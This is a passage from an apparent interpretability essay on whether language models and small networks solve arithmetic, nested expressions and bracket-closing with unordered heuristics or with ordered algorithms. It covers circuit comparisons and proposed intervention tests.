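We can compare the recursive tasks with these cases by how many rules the network uses, whether the rules have to act in order, whether they are exact within some range, and where they fail.

| Task | Rules | Order | Exact within a range? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic in Llama3-8B | many | none among the heuristics | no | no simple boundary found |
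| Comparing quantities | a few cues | none | no | when the quantities are close |
| Adding one to a binary number, natural order | one procedure | yes | yes, if the number contains a 0 | on numbers made only of ones |
| Tracking shuffles by merging | one operation, repeated | yes, layer by layer | nearly, up to about the training length | beyond that length |
| Closing a Python list | one average and a threshold | yes | no | on long lists and after stray brackets |
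| Closing several parentheses | many | mostly none | no | at three or four levels, depending on the model |

The successor shortcut is not a bag of heuristics, because every step depends on first finding the last 0, and no other rule can produce the answer when there is no 0.

Merging shuffles in pairs is also not a bag of heuristics, because later merges need the results of earlier ones. Some networks start with a parity heuristic, but it only adds one rule to an ordered computation.

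Of the recursive tasks, closing several parentheses comes closest to the bag-of-heuristics account, because the models that Rai and colleagues studied add up conflicting contributions from many heads and neurons. Many of these components are unreliable, though one head in CodeLlama is nearly perfect.

Where a network fails is, on its own, weak evidence of whether it uses a bag of heuristics. The parentheses circuit has many competing parts, yet it fails at a particular depth, and a formula can predict where the quantity cues fail. A cue-based shortcut can also consist of a single rule, such as the average that a sparse model uses to close Python lists, so "shortcut" and "bag of heuristics" are not interchangeable terms.

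### From single sums to nested expressions

Evidence that models use heuristics for single arithmetic operations does not show that they also use a bag of heuristics for nested ones. Nikankin and colleagues tested only problems with two operands, and Naganna and colleagues leave multi-step problems to future work. To solve a nested expression, a model also has to find the innermost operation and pass its result to the right place, and none of the arithmetic heuristics do this.

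The circuit in Llama3-8B could not run twice in one pass. Its most important heads for copying operands are in layers 15 and 16, but the answer becomes readable only from layer 16 onwards. In 2 + (5 − 1), the inner result would arrive too late for those heads to copy it. The model would need a second set of heads and neurons in later layers, or a different method. This may help explain why models do much worse on chains of functions when they have to answer immediately, though those tests used other models and nobody traced their circuits.

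Writing out the steps removes this obstacle. A model can write "5 − 1 = 4" and then use the same circuit for 2 + 4. It could therefore follow the recursive rule correctly while using a bag of heuristics for every operation. Any fall in accuracy on longer expressions would then come from accumulated arithmetic errors, not from a shortcut for nesting.

A bag of heuristics could also handle a whole nested expression directly. For example, if one factor in a product is even, the result is even, however deeply the other factor is nested. Rules like this could let a model narrow down an answer without computing the inner results. It is an open question whether language models do this, and the experiments on single sums cannot settle it.

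### Whether any network counts as a bag

One objection is that the account is empty, because one can describe any finite network as a collection of rules. With operands from 0 to 300, each operator has 90,601 operand pairs, and one could write a network's answer to each pair as a separate rule. A neuron's activity is also always some pattern over those pairs.

The successor function on binary numbers shows how an exact algorithm can look like a bag of heuristics. Adding 1 changes a digit exactly when every later digit is a 1. In 1011, the last three digits change and the first does not, giving 1100. A network could check all the digits at once, with one small detector for each position. Someone who examined the detectors separately would find many local rules in no apparent order, even though every detector applies the same general rule.

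Descriptions in terms of algorithms face the same difficulty. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to models with random weights, which could not do the task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched all candidate explanations for very small networks and found that several circuits and algorithms could fit the same network.

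The objection therefore applies only when the rules can be as numerous or as complicated as the researcher likes. Nikankin and colleagues partly answer it by using a fixed list of simple patterns and by predicting which neurons each sum needs. But their list has many adjustable ranges and remainders, and they chose its categories after looking at the neurons. A stricter test would fix the labels on one set of sums and use them to predict specific wrong answers on another, as the reconstruction of the list-closing circuit did with long lists.

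### What would count against the account

Evidence that a network computes each inner result and uses it in the next step would count clearly against the bag-of-heuristics account for nested expressions. In 3 × (2 + (5 − 1)), a researcher could replace the network's representation of the inner result, 4, with a representation of 7. A network that carries out the remaining steps should then answer 27, because 2 + 7 is 9 and 3 × 9 is 27. If the network instead used rules that go straight from the original numbers to the final answer, there would be no reason to expect 27. The result would have to hold for many replacement values, and replacing an irrelevant representation should not change the answer.

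Success far beyond the training depths would also count against a bag of heuristics whose rules each apply only to particular depths. Ito and colleagues' bracket-reducing network solved expressions up to depth 30. Separate rules for depths 1 and 2 could not explain this result, but a single operation that the network repeats can.

Researchers could test the lack of order more directly by removing heuristics one at a time and then together. If the heuristics' contributions add up, removing two should change an answer's score by the sum of the two separate changes. A much larger or smaller change would mean that one heuristic depends on the other or can replace it. Some interaction is likely in any deep network, so researchers would have to compare the result with the same test on a circuit whose order is known.

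High accuracy would not be enough to reject the bag-of-heuristics account, because simple rules can combine to give exact answers. For example, each number from 0 to 1,000 has a unique combination of remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. A network could work out these remainders for 226 − 68 separately and in any order. They are 4, 4 and 2, and 158 is the only number in that range that fits all three.
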